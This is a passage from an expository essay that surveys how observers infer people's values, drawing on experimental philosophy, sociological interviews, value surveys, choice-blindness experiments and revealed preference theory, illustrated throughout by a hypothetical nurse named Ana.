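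Kauppinen also mentions a simpler possibility, that saying someone values a thing may suggest that the speaker approves of it. People would then avoid saying that Jim values discrimination, whatever they thought about Jim. Kauppinen doubts this because speakers can usually cancel a suggestion by saying outright that they don't mean it, and he expects that the difference would remain even if they did. The fifth experiment counts against a parallel explanation of the results about happiness. If people withheld the word "happy" to show disapproval, learning that a bad man was evil to the core should not have made them more willing to call him happy, but it did. The result for valuing was too weak to settle the matter there.

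### Huckleberry Finn

Knobe and Roedder's racist Jim is loosely modelled on Huck, the hero of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck has learned all his life that slaves are property. He befriends a runaway slave (also called Jim) and has a chance to turn him in. He finds that he can't, and he reproaches himself for it.

According to Kauppinen, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck's desire to help Jim is closely connected to how he sees Jim, what he feels and what else he wants, so it isn't a stray inclination that happens to be stronger than his principles. His belief that he ought to turn Jim in is abstract and has little to do with the rest of him. Huck even apologises to Jim, and people don't apologise to property. Kauppinen concludes that Huck values Jim as a person, although he couldn't say so even to himself.

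This reading of Huck is persuasive because Twain's whole novel provides evidence for it. Participants in the experiments had only a few sentences about Jim, so they had to make up any other details or do without them.

Arpaly's reading also suggests a test that doesn't depend on approving of what the person values. A manager might sincerely believe in racial equality while contrary feelings affect everything he does. He warms to applicants of his own race, forgets the names of the others, and is uneasy when a black family moves in next door. If Huck's sympathy counts as valuing because it fits the rest of him, then this man probably values the company of his own race, and perhaps its advantages, whatever he believes. An interpreter who accepts the conclusion about Huck but rejects the one about the manager needs to identify some further difference between them.

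### What would separate the explanations

In a 2008 follow-up, the philosopher Chad Gonnerman used a study of how people attribute desires and moral beliefs to argue against including moral goodness in the concept of valuing. He also suggested that the ways we work out what other people think and want are themselves biased. Unlike charity, which an interpreter could defend as a policy, a bias is just a feature of how she works, and she might want to correct it if she knew about it.

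The explanations make different predictions about what else people will say:

| Explanation | Will people also attribute different beliefs and feelings to the two Jims? | Will they more readily say that an evil John values discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness is part of the concept of valuing | Not necessarily | No, since discrimination is equally bad either way |
| The principle of charity | Yes, especially ones that the story leaves out | Yes, since his evil character is evidence about him |
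| A general bias in reading minds | Yes | Depends on the bias |
| Belief in a good true self | Not necessarily | Yes |
| "Values" suggests approval | No | No |

The students in the first experiment gave the two Jims much the same beliefs and feelings. This is some evidence against a general bias, but not against charity, because the researchers asked only about attitudes that the stories had already described. Kauppinen had proposed asking about other things, such as whether the man probably feels bad when he sees anyone in serious pain, regardless of race, or would like friends of any race who share his interests. He predicted that people who said yes would be more likely to say that the man values racial equality. He thought interviews would be better still, since different readers may imagine different lives for the same man. With only 54 participants, the experiment could also have missed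 a modest difference.

The case of the evil John should distinguish the true-self explanation from a moral criterion, but the effect on valuing was too small to favour either. The charity and true-self explanations are even harder to tell apart. Kauppinen himself concludes that in such conflicts, we take the person's good attitudes to be "more deeply anchored in her true self". He and Newman's group may be describing the same tendency, which he treats as a method of interpretation and they treat as a belief about human nature.

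Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues against theories like Frankfurt's and Lewis's as accounts of how people ordinarily think. He compares two versions of a woman called Sandra. If she craves heroin and wishes she didn't, most of us think the craving isn't part of her true self. But if she has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it to fit in with her friends, we tend to think the aversion is part of her true self. She rejects her own desire in both versions, so her rejecting it can't be what determines whether we see it as part of her true self.

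Knobe then describes a case in which the options don't differ morally. Sandra keeps staying up at night to read about one subject, although on reflection she always concludes that she should concentrate on another. According to Knobe, most people say that her true self is reflected in her pull towards the subject she can't leave alone. If he is right, observers tend to identify a person's true self with what they think is good or, when nothing good or bad is at stake, with whatever moves the person without reflection.

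### Replications

The finding about the true self has held up better than many in psychology. Lee and Feldman's *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025) tested 803 Americans in a repeat of two of the three studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe. Lee and Feldman fixed their plan and had it reviewed before collecting any data.

They confirmed that people see more of someone's true self in a change for the better than in a change for the worse, but they found a smaller effect. When participants had to choose between the true self and the surface self, the type of change accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in answers in the original study and 20 per cent in theirs. (These figures are partial eta squared, which excludes variation due to other factors in the design.) They had expected the original figure to be too high.

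The influence of observers' politics, by contrast, rose from 4 per cent of the variation to 35. Some of the increase may be because Lee and Feldman switched to a nine-point scale and let people call themselves independent instead of making everyone choose between liberal and conservative. The direction of the effect is now fairly well established, but its size is still uncertain.

Lee and Feldman left out the study about homosexuality because they considered its subject too sensitive and fast-changing in the United States. They also did not test attributions of valuing. The first experiment by Newman, De Freitas and Knobe replicated the original finding about valuing, but Knobe also worked on the original study, and the sample was small.

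Lee and Feldman cite 2018 work by De Freitas and colleagues, who found a consistent tendency across cultures, and among misanthropes, to regard the true self as good. That makes it less likely that the tendency is a product of American optimism. But people who agree that the true self is good may still disagree about what goodness is, and they would then attribute different values to the same person.

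### From Jim to Ana

None of these experiments could have discovered what anyone values. Jim is fictional, so nothing is true of him beyond what Knobe and Roedder wrote and what follows from it. When the students declined to say that he values discrimination, they couldn't have been wrong about him in the way a social worker can be wrong about Ana.

For the same reason, the experiments can't show whether observers' morals make their attributions worse. Kauppinen argues that they often make them better. A stranger is much more likely than not to know that it is wrong to kick a man who is on the ground, so it is sensible to start by assuming that she cares about such things. To test this, researchers would have to establish people's values independently, then check whether charitable observers describe those values more accurately than suspicious ones do.

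Even if charity works on average, it will mislead us about unusual people. An interpreter who thinks grass-counting is pointless may keep looking for what the grass counter *really* cares about long after the evidence has run out. If she thinks doubt is healthy, she may see Ruth's occasional doubts as the real Ruth and her prayers against them as her church's influence. Ruth's minister would probably say the opposite, and both would feel they had simply understood her.

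The interpretation test for an implicit conception of the good is especially vulnerable to this because it relies on someone's judgment about which account of a life is best. Ana could be living for the people who need her or for music. An interpreter who admires self-sacrifice has a motive to conclude that she lives for her patients and her brother, while one who thinks that women do too much for other people has a motive to conclude that she lives for the choir. Ana's actions and feelings may support both readings about equally, and the experiments found that observers' morals made a difference in cases of that kind.

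Jahn and Beck describe a surface account of valuing, on which Ana's values consist in how she tends to act, feel and deliberate. On this account, an interpreter should be wary of any appeal to what Ana is like deep down. The layer account allows for something beneath these tendencies, but it would still have to be a mental state of Ana's, and the interpreter needs some evidence for it besides their own sense of what a good person would care about.

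A practical precaution is to reverse the moral content, as Knobe and Roedder did. Suppose the social worker writes that Ana really values caring for her brother, and puts her complaints about it down to tiredness. The social worker can ask herself what she would have written about a woman who spent as many evenings at a casino, complained about it as often, and was as upset when she couldn't go. If she would have called that a habit the woman wanted to escape, she needs to point to something in Ana's life that justifies the different description. There may well be something, such as the way Ana talks to her brother when she thinks nobody is listening. It would also help to show the same notes to a colleague with different morals, before either has heard the other's opinion.

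## What people say in interviews and surveys

The social worker could also ask Ana what makes her life worthwhile. Sociologists and psychologists have asked many thousands of people questions like this. A good number answered badly, and researchers still disagree about whether these people lack values or only lack practice at describing them.

### People who can't explain themselves

*Habits of the Heart* (1985), by the sociologist Robert Bellah and four colleagues, reports on interviews with more than 200 Americans, nearly all of them white and middle class. The interviewers asked about marriage, work, therapy and public life. They pressed people for their reasons, and then for the reasons behind those reasons.

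One of the main people Bellah and colleagues describe is Brian Palmer, a Californian businessman who worked very long hours until his marriage broke down. He then looked after his children, remarried, and came to put his family ahead of his career. He was clear that his life had improved, but he explained the change mostly by saying that he found the new life more satisfying. When the interviewer asked why lying was wrong, he could say only that it was basic and part of him. Bellah and colleagues concluded that Brian lacked the language to explain the commitments that defined his life, and that this made them precarious.

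The first conclusion fits the transcript better than the second. To show that Brian's commitments were precarious, the researchers would have needed to follow him for several years and compare him with equally devoted fathers who could explain themselves. Jeffrey Stout, an American philosopher of religion, objected in *Ethics after Babel* (1988) that Brian's reasons were perfectly good. Brian could say what was wrong with his old life and what was better about his new one. He faltered only when the interviewer wanted a general justification for things that nobody around him doubted, as most philosophers would.

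The sociologist Christian Smith and his colleagues heard similar answers from a younger group. In interviews from 2008, reported in *Lost in Transition* (2011), they asked 230 Americans aged 18 to 23 how they told right from wrong and whether they had recently faced a moral dilemma. About a third said they didn't know what makes anything right or wrong. Six in ten treated morality as a matter for each individual to decide. About two thirds either couldn't think of a dilemma or described a different kind of problem, such as whether they could afford an apartment.

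Christian Smith blamed the adults who had raised and taught these young people without giving them the tools for moral reasoning. But he didn't ask their grandparents the same questions, and they might have done no better. He also asked mostly about right and wrong, and someone with no theory of right and wrong can still know very well what she lives for. The apartment answers show that many of his interviewees didn't recognise the phrase "moral dilemma", but not whether they had ever agonised over leaving a friend in trouble.

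### Choosing an answer from a list

Christian Smith's interviews were part of the National Study of Youth and Religion. Its researchers surveyed more than 3,000 American teenagers by telephone in 2002 and 2003, questioned most of them again in 2005, and interviewed a smaller group at length. In *Motivation and justification*, Vaisey (2009) used both the surveys and the interviews to test whether people who explain themselves poorly might still have values that guide them.

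In the first survey, the researchers asked the teenagers what they would do if they were unsure what was right. The teenagers had to choose one of four answers: do what would make them happy, do what would help them get ahead, follow the advice of a parent or another respected adult, or do what God or scripture says is right. Vaisey then looked at the behavior they reported when the researchers called again, including using marijuana, cheating at school and volunteering.

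In the long interviews, the teenagers couldn't state clear principles of moral judgment. But their choice from the list strongly predicted their later behaviour, even after Vaisey adjusted for things like family background and religious involvement. For example, those who chose God or scripture tended to report less misbehaviour than those who chose their own happiness.

Vaisey explains this by distinguishing "discursive" thought, which we use to justify ourselves, from "practical" thought, which moves us to act. He compares answering interview questions to describing a suspect to a police artist, and choosing from a list of answers to picking the suspect out of a lineup. Most of us can immediately recognize a face that we couldn't describe well enough for an artist to draw.

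The comparison is a good one, and it counts against taking Brian's silence as a sign of emptiness. But a witness at an identity parade can pick out the wrong man, especially if the right one isn't there, and a fixed list of answers carries the same risk. A girl who would ring her older sister had no answer that quite fitted her, and one who would ring her mother *and* pray had to drop one of them. We also learn from the question how a teenager would settle a doubt, but not what she wants in her life.

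Another problem is that the teenagers reported their own behaviour. A boy who likes to come across as devout may choose the answer about God and later keep quiet about the marijuana. Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, accuse both interviewers and survey researchers of an "attitudinal fallacy", the assumption that what people say shows what they do. They prefer ethnography, in which the researcher spends months or years watching people. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, reports Vaisey's reply that the correlation between what people say and what they later do is imperfect but still relatively high.

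### In defence of interviews

Sociologists who rely on long interviews think Vaisey inferred too much from the answers to one question. In *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, Lamont and Swidler (2014) write that people may have a single deep set of motivating values, or complex and contradictory motives that lead them to different choices at different times. They argue that researchers have to find out which is true, rather than assume the first when they design the survey.

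Ann Swidler, one of Bellah's co-authors, had good reason to take the second possibility seriously. When she interviewed middle-class Americans about love, she challenged their reasoning more aggressively than textbooks on interviewing recommend. She found that people could produce several incompatible arguments for how they lived. They thought about love one way when deciding whether to commit to someone, and quite differently when trying to keep a marriage going. When she asked about abstract values, they often answered by imagining a particular case and testing the general claim against it.

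This suggests a better way to question someone like Ana. She may have nothing to say about what makes life worthwhile but plenty about a colleague who took the job at the private clinic. Michèle Lamont used a similar method with French and American men matched by education and occupation, asking whom they felt similar to, respected and looked down on. People make such distinctions all the time without noticing. If Taylor is right that we all have standards for judging which desires are worthy, these questions can help us learn the standards of people who couldn't state them.

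Pugh (2013), in *What good are interviews for thinking about culture?*, also denies that interviews yield only rationalisations. She thinks a careful interviewer can learn about four things:

- **The honourable**, or what a person thinks it is admirable to say.
- **The schematic**, which includes the metaphors and categories she thinks with.
- **The visceral**, meaning the feelings that show in her jokes, pauses and changes of subject.
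- **Meta-feelings**, or how she feels about what she feels.

Suppose Ana says that of course family comes first, then adds that she sometimes dreads her brother's appointments and is ashamed of it. A survey researcher would probably record only the first remark. Pugh would treat the contradiction as evidence. Ana's shame is better evidence that she values her brother than her first remark is, because anyone might say that family comes first.

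Interviews can mislead us in the other direction too. Lamont and Swidler admit that interviews encourage people to tell coherent stories, and that a life told in hindsight seems to have had a direction it lacked at the time. They also note that a formal interview may feel strange to someone who doesn't share the interviewer's middle-class manners. Dworkin's beer drinker could easily seem to have fewer values than the scholar because he has been asked about them less often.

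### Rating abstract values

Psychologists often avoid the difficulty by supplying the words. The most influential such questionnaire is Shalom Schwartz's 1992 value survey. Respondents read a list of 56 items, such as "social power", "loyal" and "an exciting life", each with a short explanation. They rate how important each item is as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (supreme importance) to 0 (no importance), or −1 if it is opposed to their values.

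Schwartz sorts the items into ten broader values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle. Benevolence (concern for people close to us) is next to universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), and both are opposite power and achievement. A 2012 revision of the theory divides the ten values into 19.

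The circle comes from a statistical procedure. Schwartz calculates the correlation between each of the 1,540 possible pairs of the 56 items, across all the people in a sample. A computer program then places the items on a flat map, with highly correlated items close together and items with low or negative correlations far apart. He draws lines on the map to check whether each value's items occupy their own region and whether the regions fan out from the centre in the order his theory predicts. The results from the first 40 samples, drawn from 20 countries, mostly matched the theory.

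The circle therefore describes how people differ from one another. People who care a lot about power tend to care less than others about equality, presumably because the two are hard to pursue together. But a particular person may feel no conflict between them. A campaigner, for example, may want power because she wants equality, and one person like her would have little effect on the overall pattern.

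How well the ratings predict behaviour depends on the value. Anat Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared people's ratings with how often they did things that express each value. Ratings of stimulation and tradition were strongly related to behaviour, while ratings of security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were only weakly related to it. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure is part of the reason, since most people help their friends whether or not they rate helpfulness highly.

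In later research, correlations between a single value and a single kind of behaviour have seldom been much above 0.3. With a correlation of 0.3 and the usual bell-shaped distribution of scores, about 60 per cent of people who score above average on a value will also be above average in the matching behaviour, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. This is useful for comparing thousands of people, but it is a poor basis for predicting what one person will do on a particular day.

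Even a perfectly accurate set of ratings would leave out much of a conception of the good. Ana might give high marks to loyalty and helpfulness, and her brother would appear nowhere. Neither would the choir, though some of her pleasure in it might raise her score for enjoying life. The two hospice volunteers, one serving God and the other sure that nobody should die alone, could give the same marks to helpfulness for entirely different reasons. (The religious volunteer would probably score higher on tradition, which tells us something about her outlook but not what she believes.)

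We also can't use the ratings to predict how people will resolve many of the conflicts that matter most. If Ana ranks benevolence above achievement, we might expect her to turn down a promotion for her brother's sake. But if he has a crisis while one of her patients is dying, the ranking doesn't help us predict whom she will go to, because helping either one would be benevolent.

### Asking what makes life meaningful

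An open question lets people name what they care about. Pew Research Center (2021), an American polling organisation, asked nearly 19,000 adults in 17 advanced economies, "What aspects of your life do you currently find meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying?" In 16 of the 17, interviewers asked by telephone and wrote down the answers in the respondent's language. Researchers then sorted the answers by topic.

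Family came first in 14 of the 17 economies. Almost everyone who answered could name something, as Brian Palmer could have, so people can evidently list parts of a conception of the good much more easily than they can justify them.

In the median economy, though, only 38 per cent mentioned family. Many of the others surely care about their families, but some were probably busy or thought it too obvious to mention. In an earlier Pew study of Americans, published in 2018, few people mentioned pets when they answered in their own words, but when Pew gave another sample a list, nearly half said that caring for pets gave them a great deal of meaning. So although answers to an open question are good evidence of what people value, the fact that someone left something out is very poor evidence that they don't value it.

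Pew asked what people *currently* find meaningful *or satisfying*, but the most important thing in someone's life may not be satisfying at the moment. If Ana's brother had been in hospital all month, she might have talked about the choir. Other people mentioned health or a decent income, which they may value as final ends or only because they need them for everything else. The question also didn't prompt anyone to say which of the things they named came first.

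### Defending answers they never gave

All these methods assume that people can at least recognise their own answers. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) cast doubt on this with a conjuring trick in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a questionnaire on a clipboard. Some rated abstract moral principles from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale.

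The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a second set of statements, some of which said the opposite. The ratings stayed in place, so a woman who had given a 9 to forbidding surveillance now saw her 9 next to a statement that it ought to be permitted. The researchers asked each participant to read out three answers, two of them reversed, and explain them.

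Participants corrected just under half of the reversed answers, usually by saying that they must have misread the question. Of all participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged that 53 per cent of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had first said.

A lack of opinions doesn't fully explain these results. The researchers left out answers at the midpoint of the scale, and the accepted reversals moved people's positions by 4.4 points on average. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was more extreme, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral views in general were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

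Later experiments used political questions. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered voters' replies during a Swedish election campaign so that they matched the opposing coalition's views. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran one experiment in the streets of Buenos Aires and a much larger one online, just before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) describes research that made people's opinions of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump look more moderate than they were.

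| Experiment | Altered answers that participants noticed or corrected |
|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, moral principles | 44% |
| Hall and colleagues, current moral issues | 50% |
| Hall and colleagues, Swedish election | No more than 22% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, in person | 40% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, online | 45% |
| *Depolarizing American voters*, first experiment | 12% |
| *Depolarizing American voters*, second experiment | 41% |

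The basic effect is well established, although its size depends heavily on the method. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests why a paper form may be so convincing. People don't expect marks on paper to change, so a participant who sees her own marks has to conclude either that she holds these views or that she made several large mistakes on a simple form. Online, she can blame the software. On this explanation, people use the form as evidence about what they think. That is reasonable, but they wouldn't need to if they had a clear view of their own attitudes.

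Hall and colleagues considered two ways to dismiss their results and disliked both. The first is to say that an attitude isn't real if the person who holds it will argue against it a minute later, but that would mean half of the participants had no real attitudes about the most prominent moral issues in the news. The second is to blame the rating scale, but that would make a great many other surveys worthless too. Lars Hall gave a more positive interpretation to Scientific American, saying that the experiment shows "how open and flexible people can actually be".

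The Argentine results show that this flexibility has limits. Rieznik and colleagues altered people's answers, then told them that they agreed more with the candidate they opposed. None of the 56 people in the street experiment changed their voting intention, even though they had accepted false reports of their opinions. Online, 5 per cent did, against 3.9 per cent of a control group with unaltered answers, which is not a significant difference. When the researchers asked people in the street why they hadn't switched, some said they had strong feelings against the other party, and others said the questions had missed what they really believed.

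People online were also less confident in altered answers than in their own, even when they didn't ask to change them. Rieznik and colleagues take this as a sign that people can detect a deception unconsciously. But the position of the altered answers may explain at least part of the difference. The website always moved them to just beyond the midpoint, and people may be less sure of any answer that close to the middle.

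Defending a false answer can also change what someone thinks. In a 2018 study by Strandberg and colleagues, people who accepted altered versions of their own political answers shifted their attitudes in that direction, and the shift was still detectable a week later. This gives some experimental support to Taylor's claim that articulating a commitment can alter it, though the participants were articulating a commitment they had never made.

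### Silence and fluency

If Ana can't answer the social worker, she has no explicit conception of the good ready to state. How much this tells us about an implicit one depends on the question. Devoted people often can't say why their families matter, so failing to answer that question tells us almost nothing. It would tell us more if Ana couldn't think of anyone she admired or anything she would hate to lose, and picked one answer from a list this week and another the next. Unless she was exhausted, frightened or depressed at the time, the social worker would then have some reason to suspect that she had little implicit conception of the good either.

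A fluent answer shows that someone has the words to describe a conception of the good. She may have learned them in church, at university or from a therapist. She may also live by them, but fluency doesn't show that she does, since the participants who argued for the wrong side were fluent too. Her answer is better evidence if she had said something like it before anyone asked, if it explains a choice that required her to give something up, or if she objects when someone misstates it slightly.

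The social worker could use that last point without any trickery, by reading the notes back to Ana and inviting her to correct them. Ana would almost certainly object if the social worker had written that the choir came before her brother. She would probably be less likely to object to a misstated general principle, since the Swedish participants accepted altered principles at least as often as altered statements on topical issues. If Ana had said that everyone deserves looking after, and the social worker had written that people should look after their own, she might well accept it and sign.

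## What people's choices show about their values

The social worker could also look at what Ana does with her time and money instead of asking her questions. Economists have long preferred this kind of evidence, because anyone can observe a choice and the chooser usually gives something up to make it. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces this approach to a 1938 paper by the American economist Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of supposedly unobservable things like utility. Economists call the approach revealed preference, on the idea that if Ana takes one thing when she could have had another, she ranks the first at least as high.

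### When choices fit a ranking

Suppose Ana spends £40 a month on concert tickets and taxis. In May, tickets cost £10 and taxi rides £5, and she buys three tickets and two rides. In June the prices swap, so tickets cost £5 and rides £10. Here are two things she might do:

| | June purchase | Its cost at May prices | Cost of the May purchase at June prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 6 tickets, 1 ride | £65 | £35 |
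| Inconsistent | 2 tickets, 3 rides | £35 | £35 |

In the consistent case, Ana could have repeated her May purchase in June and kept £5, so she must prefer her June purchase. She couldn't have afforded it in May, so her choice then doesn't conflict with this preference. In the inconsistent case, each month she turns down the other month's purchase even though it is cheaper. We would have to rank each purchase above the other, which is impossible.

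With more purchases, the conflict may only appear in a longer circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) define it in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, the generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids any circle of revealed preferences that includes at least one strict preference. A purchase is revealed preferred to another if the other would have cost no more at the time, and strictly preferred if the other would have cost less.

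In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that passing this test is all it takes. If Ana's purchases pass, we can give every bundle of goods a score, with higher scores for bundles that contain more, so that she always bought the highest-scoring bundle she could afford. (Without the assumption that more is better, the test would be empty, because any purchases at all would fit someone who was indifferent between everything.)

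We can find the scores by looking for a number *u* for each purchase and a positive number *λ* for each month, such that for any two months *s* and *t*:

*u*(*s*) ≤ *u*(*t*) + *λ*(*t*) × (cost of *s*'s purchase at *t*'s prices − cost of *t*'s purchase at *t*'s prices)

If we set both *λ*s to 1 and May's score to 0, June's score in the consistent case can be at most 65 − 40 = 25. It must be at least 5 because the May purchase would have been £5 cheaper in June. Any number from 5 to 25 will do, so the scores give the order of the two purchases but not how much more Ana likes one of them. In the inconsistent case, each score would have to be lower than the other, whatever *λ*s we used.

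Economists have a similar condition for choices from a menu. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the weak axiom of revealed preference requires that if someone chooses X when Y is available, she never chooses Y over X from another menu that has both. Sensible people break this rule without being confused about what they value. Erna, a dinner guest, politely declines the last apple, but would take it if there were also an orange. Another guest would stay for tea, but goes home when his host offers him a choice of tea or cocaine.

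We could save the rule by treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options, but we only know to draw that distinction because we already know that Erna cares about manners. If any difference in circumstances created a new option, no two choices could conflict, and we would learn nothing from her choices passing the test.

### Ana's extra shift

Even a consistent ranking isn't a conception of the good. Hausman (2023) points out in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that the usual axioms put no limit on what people can prefer. Someone who consistently sought pain and suffering for herself could satisfy them. Ana's purchases also don't show whether she takes taxis to see her brother sooner or because she hates the bus, so we can't tell whether the rides serve one of her final ends.

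Suppose Ana takes an extra shift instead of going to choir practice. She may have done it out of devotion to her patients, because she needed the money, or because she was afraid of her manager. The first reason is a good candidate for part of her conception of the good. The second might be, indirectly, if the money is for her brother's care. The third is evidence about her manager rather than her values. But in all three cases, her choice shows the same thing, that she ranked the shift above choir practice.

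Ana's choice may not reveal even that much. Hausman argues that we can't infer preferences from choices without knowing what the person believes. If Ana wrongly thought the choirmaster had cancelled practice, she never turned it down. Beck repeats the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of Sam, a woman who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would probably be wrong about what she will do next time.

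Hausman adds that people have preferences about things they can't choose. Ana would rather her brother recovered than stayed ill, but she can't choose which happens. She can also prefer something without thinking it better for herself. Hausman's example is Abigail, who wants the Republicans to win the Senate although she is convinced that it won't affect her interests. So even if Ana did prefer the shift, we couldn't conclude that she expected to benefit from it.

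Some economists reply that they never meant to describe anyone's mind. They use "Ana prefers the shift" as shorthand for a pattern in her choices, and they can predict what she will do from that pattern without relying on a psychological theory. Beck objects that they could then no longer explain a choice by a preference, since they would be saying that she chose the shift because she chose it. Even if the economists' definition works for economics, the social worker still has to find out why Ana makes those choices.

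Hausman himself takes a preference to be a ranking that accounts for everything the person considers relevant. Knowing Ana's preference in this sense would reveal more about her mind, but the patients, the money and the manager all go into the same ranking. To separate them, we would have to change one at a time. Ana might refuse the shift if another experienced nurse had offered to cover it, if it was unpaid, or if the manager was on holiday and wouldn't find out. We would learn far more about her reasons from a few such refusals than from seeing her work the usual Thursday shift a hundred times.

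### Bets, prices and invented preferences

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's rankings can depend on how we ask for them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, gave male undergraduates pairs of bets like this one:

- **The safe bet:** a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
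- **The long shot:** a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

The bets are worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). The students first chose the bet in each pair that they would rather play, and later priced each bet separately. Anyone with a settled ranking should put the higher price on the bet he chose. But in the first experiment, with 173 students, 73 per cent put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

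A student who stood by all of his answers could lose money without playing either bet. Suppose he prefers the safe bet but values it at $4 and the long shot at $6. He should be willing to buy the long shot for $6, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for $4.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by how people price a bet. People start with the amount they could win and adjust it down for the odds, so the $16 strongly influences the price. People choosing between bets have no such natural starting point. The reversals also occur outside laboratory studies of students. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports them among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, even for bets that lose money on average.

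Many psychologists have inferred that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, as Ana may have formed her view about being of use during the pause before she answered her friend. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly thought that when we weigh reasons in a decision, we give them weights that they didn't have before. The experiments alone don't quite establish that preferences are constructed. Two methods that give opposite rankings can't both be measuring a ranking that people already had, but one of them could be, while the other introduces a bias. Still, there is no good reason to treat either method as the accurate one, and it is hard to believe that the students had a view about these bets before they came in.

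People are most likely to construct preferences about things they have never had reason to consider. Ana has been making choices about her brother for years, and a change of wording wouldn't lead her to rank him below the choir. But she may have no settled view about how much money a missed rehearsal is worth. She would probably name a sum if the hospital asked for one, but we shouldn't treat it as a measure of how much she values singing.

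### The rational agent inside

Invented and unstable preferences are a problem for anyone who wants to give people what they prefer. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein address this problem by recommending changes to how options are presented, without removing any, to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". In their best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. The director can't avoid influencing them, so she may as well put the fruit where they will see it.

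She can't learn what the customers judge better from their choices, because those choices depend on the display. Thaler and Sunstein therefore ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control, which is close to using ideal deliberation as a test. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, we can find the agent's true preferences by correcting the shell's faults. They see no reason to believe that this agent exists.

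In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and then said what they would sell it for. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, but the median value they put on the mug was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. It seems irrational for this difference in presentation to more than double the price, but that doesn't show which price is mistaken.

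They then imagine an ordinary customer, Joe, and a version of him called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cream cake. Suppose these facts don't settle which is better overall. He has the same feelings as Joe, so he is still drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by taking it. Removing all Joe's errors therefore needn't reveal a preference that is independent of the display. We could insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options, but SuperReasoner might then have to make up a ranking arbitrarily, and it would be odd to say that this ranking had been hidden in Joe.

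This is convincing when a person's reasons don't settle the choice, as they often don't with cake. It is less convincing when she has a clear aim and chooses badly. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who buys electricity on a complicated tariff, when a rival supplier sells the same electricity for less, has probably made a mistake by her own standards.

In response, Sunstein (2017) separates such cases in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*. Some people, like the electricity customer, have clear preferences before they are nudged and need help to satisfy them. Others have a problem with self-control. At four in the morning Ana wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't, so we know which of the two desires she endorses. In Sunstein's remaining cases, people would be content with more than one outcome, or the nudge shapes the preference.

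Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example from Sunstein of a preference that depends on context. Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap, basic health plan, and she prefers it. In a parallel world, her employer enrols her in an expensive, comprehensive plan, and she prefers that one. Sunstein suggests that in such cases we could study people's welfare directly, or see what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice.

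According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), a blog's outline of Robert Sugden's rejoinder, he argues that if Mary's preferences depend on the context, we can't use them to decide which context to put her in. He seems to be right. Other informed people's choices may be useful advice for Mary, but they aren't her judgment, and a measure of her welfare based on them could conflict with what she thinks in both contexts.

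Infante and colleagues describe an alternative from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who separate the things a person chooses between from the "ancillary conditions" of the choice, such as how the food is displayed. If she chooses one thing over another under all conditions, the planner should respect that. If her choice changes with the conditions, the planner can discard choices made when something impaired her attention or understanding, but must accept any ambiguity that remains.

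Imagine that Ana's hospital tries two rotas. Under the first, nurses work an extra Thursday shift unless they object, and under the second they work it only if they volunteer. Ana never objects and never volunteers, so she works on Thursdays under the first rota and sings in her choir under the second. Under both, she keeps the days of her brother's appointments free. Bernheim and Rangel's method therefore ranks the appointments above extra shifts, but it leaves the shift and the choir unranked unless we have reason to discard one of the choices, perhaps because the hospital announced the first rota at the bottom of a long e-mail.

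The result is a partial ranking, as we should expect from someone with a partial conception of the good. It is also limited enough to be credible. But somebody has to decide which conditions are irrelevant. If Ana thinks it selfish to opt out of a shift and generous to volunteer for one, the difference between an opt-out rota and an opt-in rota matters to her, and a planner who ignored it would misdescribe her choice.

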